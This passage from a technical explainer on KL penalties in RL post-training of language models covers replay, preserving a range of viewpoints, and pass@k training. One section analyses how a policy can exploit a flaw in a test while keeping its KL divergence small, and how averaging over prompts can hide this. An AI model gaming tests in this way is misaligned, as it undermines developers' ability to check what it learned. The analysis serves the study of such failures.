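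Comparisons with replay, which mixes earlier material into training, are another reason to measure old skills directly. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared a KL penalty with replaying a model's own earlier successes. On mathematics, the penalty led to smaller gains and more forgetting than replay at the same learning rate. On coding problems, where the starting model could already solve nearly everything within 64 attempts, the penalty preserved most of that ability.

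A KL penalty can also be combined with replayed pretraining data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that penalising KL divergence on this data prevents forgetting better than training the model to predict it, the method used for InstructGPT. This is the same kind of penalty as before, but it applies to different text and has its own coefficient.

### Bad plans at a small divergence

A policy can also stay close to the reference in its wording while pursuing a bad plan, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. Gibberish, by contrast, incurs a large KL penalty because nearly every token is unlikely under the reference. If a policy always writes the same 500 tokens and the reference gives each a probability of one in 1,000, the divergence is about 3,450 nats.

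A policy can adopt a bad plan with far less divergence. Suppose the reference policy follows the plan in 1% of its responses. A policy that always follows the plan, and writes exactly as the reference does when following it, has a divergence of −log 0.01 = 4.6 nats, regardless of response length. At β = 0.05, the penalty is only 0.23 points of reward, and the policy is within both the 6-nat and 10-nat targets that Ziegler and colleagues used.

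A limit on average divergence still restricts how common a rare plan can become. If the reference follows a plan once in a million responses to a prompt, a policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can follow it at most 1.2% of the time. The maximum is 9.5% at 1 nat and 76% at 10 nats. A tight limit therefore helps protect against plans that the reference almost never follows, but not against those it already follows fairly often.

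Averaging over prompts weakens this protection. An average divergence of 0.1 nats could consist of 10 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. The policy could then follow the rare plan 76% of the time on the prompts where doing so increases reward. Detecting this requires checking the responses themselves, because a harmful change and a harmless one can have the same average divergence.

### Keeping more than one point of view

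For some prompts, acceptability depends on the range of responses rather than on any single response. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether to put individual choice or the group first. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of six such cultural divides, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions.

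The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't ask for a particular view, which the researchers call default collapse. They also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, and a smaller β increased this effect in both RLHF and DPO. Much of the problem was that the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. In Llama-3.1, a little extra training on recognition raised both recognition and the ability to follow such instructions from near zero to over 90%, while mostly preserving the model's default view.

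Raising β would preserve more of the original range of views, but it would also weaken everything else the reward teaches. Dierking and colleagues instead add a limit on how far the policy's mix of views, p, can be from a target mix, q. With a coefficient κ for this limit, the objective for one prompt becomes

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − κ · KL(p ‖ q).

They prove that the best policy changes only how often each view appears. Within each view, the responses keep the same proportions as in the ordinary tilted policy. If p_β is the ordinary tilted policy's mix of views, the new mix is

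p(s) ∝ p_β(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, where α = κ/(κ + β).

For example, suppose the reference policy expresses two views equally often, and half of the responses expressing each view are well written. The reward gives one point for the first view and one point for good writing. At β = 0.1, more than 99.99% of the ordinary tilted policy's responses are well written, but only about one in 22,000 expresses the second view. Raising β to 1.1 increases the second view's share to 29%, but reduces the share of well-written responses to 71%.

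Keeping β at 0.1 and adding an equal target with κ = 1 also gives the second view 29% of the responses, and over 99.99% are still well written. No β in the ordinary objective achieves both, because changing β affects the mix of views and the quality of the writing together. With the added target, the second view's share is still 27% even as β approaches zero.

During training, stance-distribution matching uses one language model to identify prompts where the views matter and another to rate the responses. It pools the ratings from many prompts and penalises differences from the target mix of views. In preliminary tests in two settings, the method moved the mix closer to the target, while training still shifted the model towards the rewarded side of a different divide.

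A model could meet a target of an equal split between two sides, pooled across prompts, by taking one side on half the prompts and the opposite side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider a pooled target more natural than a target for each prompt, which would make the model vary its stance when someone repeats a question. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves the model's ability to take either side on request.

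### Success within several attempts

A similar conflict arises when users can try a problem several times. Fine-tuning often makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but reduces the range of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. Matrenok and colleagues call this sharpening. Training for pass@k (success in at least one of k attempts) counters sharpening by giving each prompt its own KL coefficient.

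The effect is large even with two equally common prompts. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time on a hard prompt and 50% of the time on an easy one. The two policies below have the same average divergence, 0.63 nats:

| Objective | Success, hard | Success, easy | KL, hard | KL, easy | Average success | Average pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, β = 0.276 | 27% | 97% | 0.68 | 0.57 | 62% | 86% |
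| Pass@4, β = 0.2 | 41% | 67% | 1.20 | 0.06 | 54% | 93% |

The first policy is better for someone who gets one attempt, and the second for someone who gets four. Almost all of the second policy's divergence comes from the hard prompt, where its effective coefficient is 0.24, compared with 1.40 on the easy prompt.

To set these coefficients before training, Matrenok and colleagues estimate the reference policy's success rate, p₀, from a sample of its responses to each prompt. They then find the best policy's success rate, p, by solving

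k(1 − p)^(k−1) = β · log[p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))],

and calculate the prompt's coefficient from p. Their method, KAPPO, can use the coefficients directly in DPO or rescale the rewards for other algorithms. It can train on one new response per prompt, and the initial sampling adds at most 5% to the training time. In tests on mathematics, it performed about as well as PKPO, a specialised method that needs at least k new responses per prompt.

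For the main test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the MATH dataset and evaluated them on the AIME 2026 competition. After ordinary training, the improvement over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew. Compared with ordinary training, training for two or four attempts usually led to somewhat lower single-attempt accuracy but better results when the models had many attempts.

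When responses can earn partial credit and the goal is the highest score among k responses, Matrenok and colleagues show that the effective coefficient depends on each response's score as well as on the prompt. Even a separate β for every prompt is not enough, and the developer has to transform the rewards. They tested a transformation based on how each response ranked among the reference policy's responses, using programming problems where the reward was the share of test cases passed. As the number of attempts increased, the starting model eventually caught up with the ordinarily trained one, while models trained for two or four attempts kept more of their advantage over the starting model.
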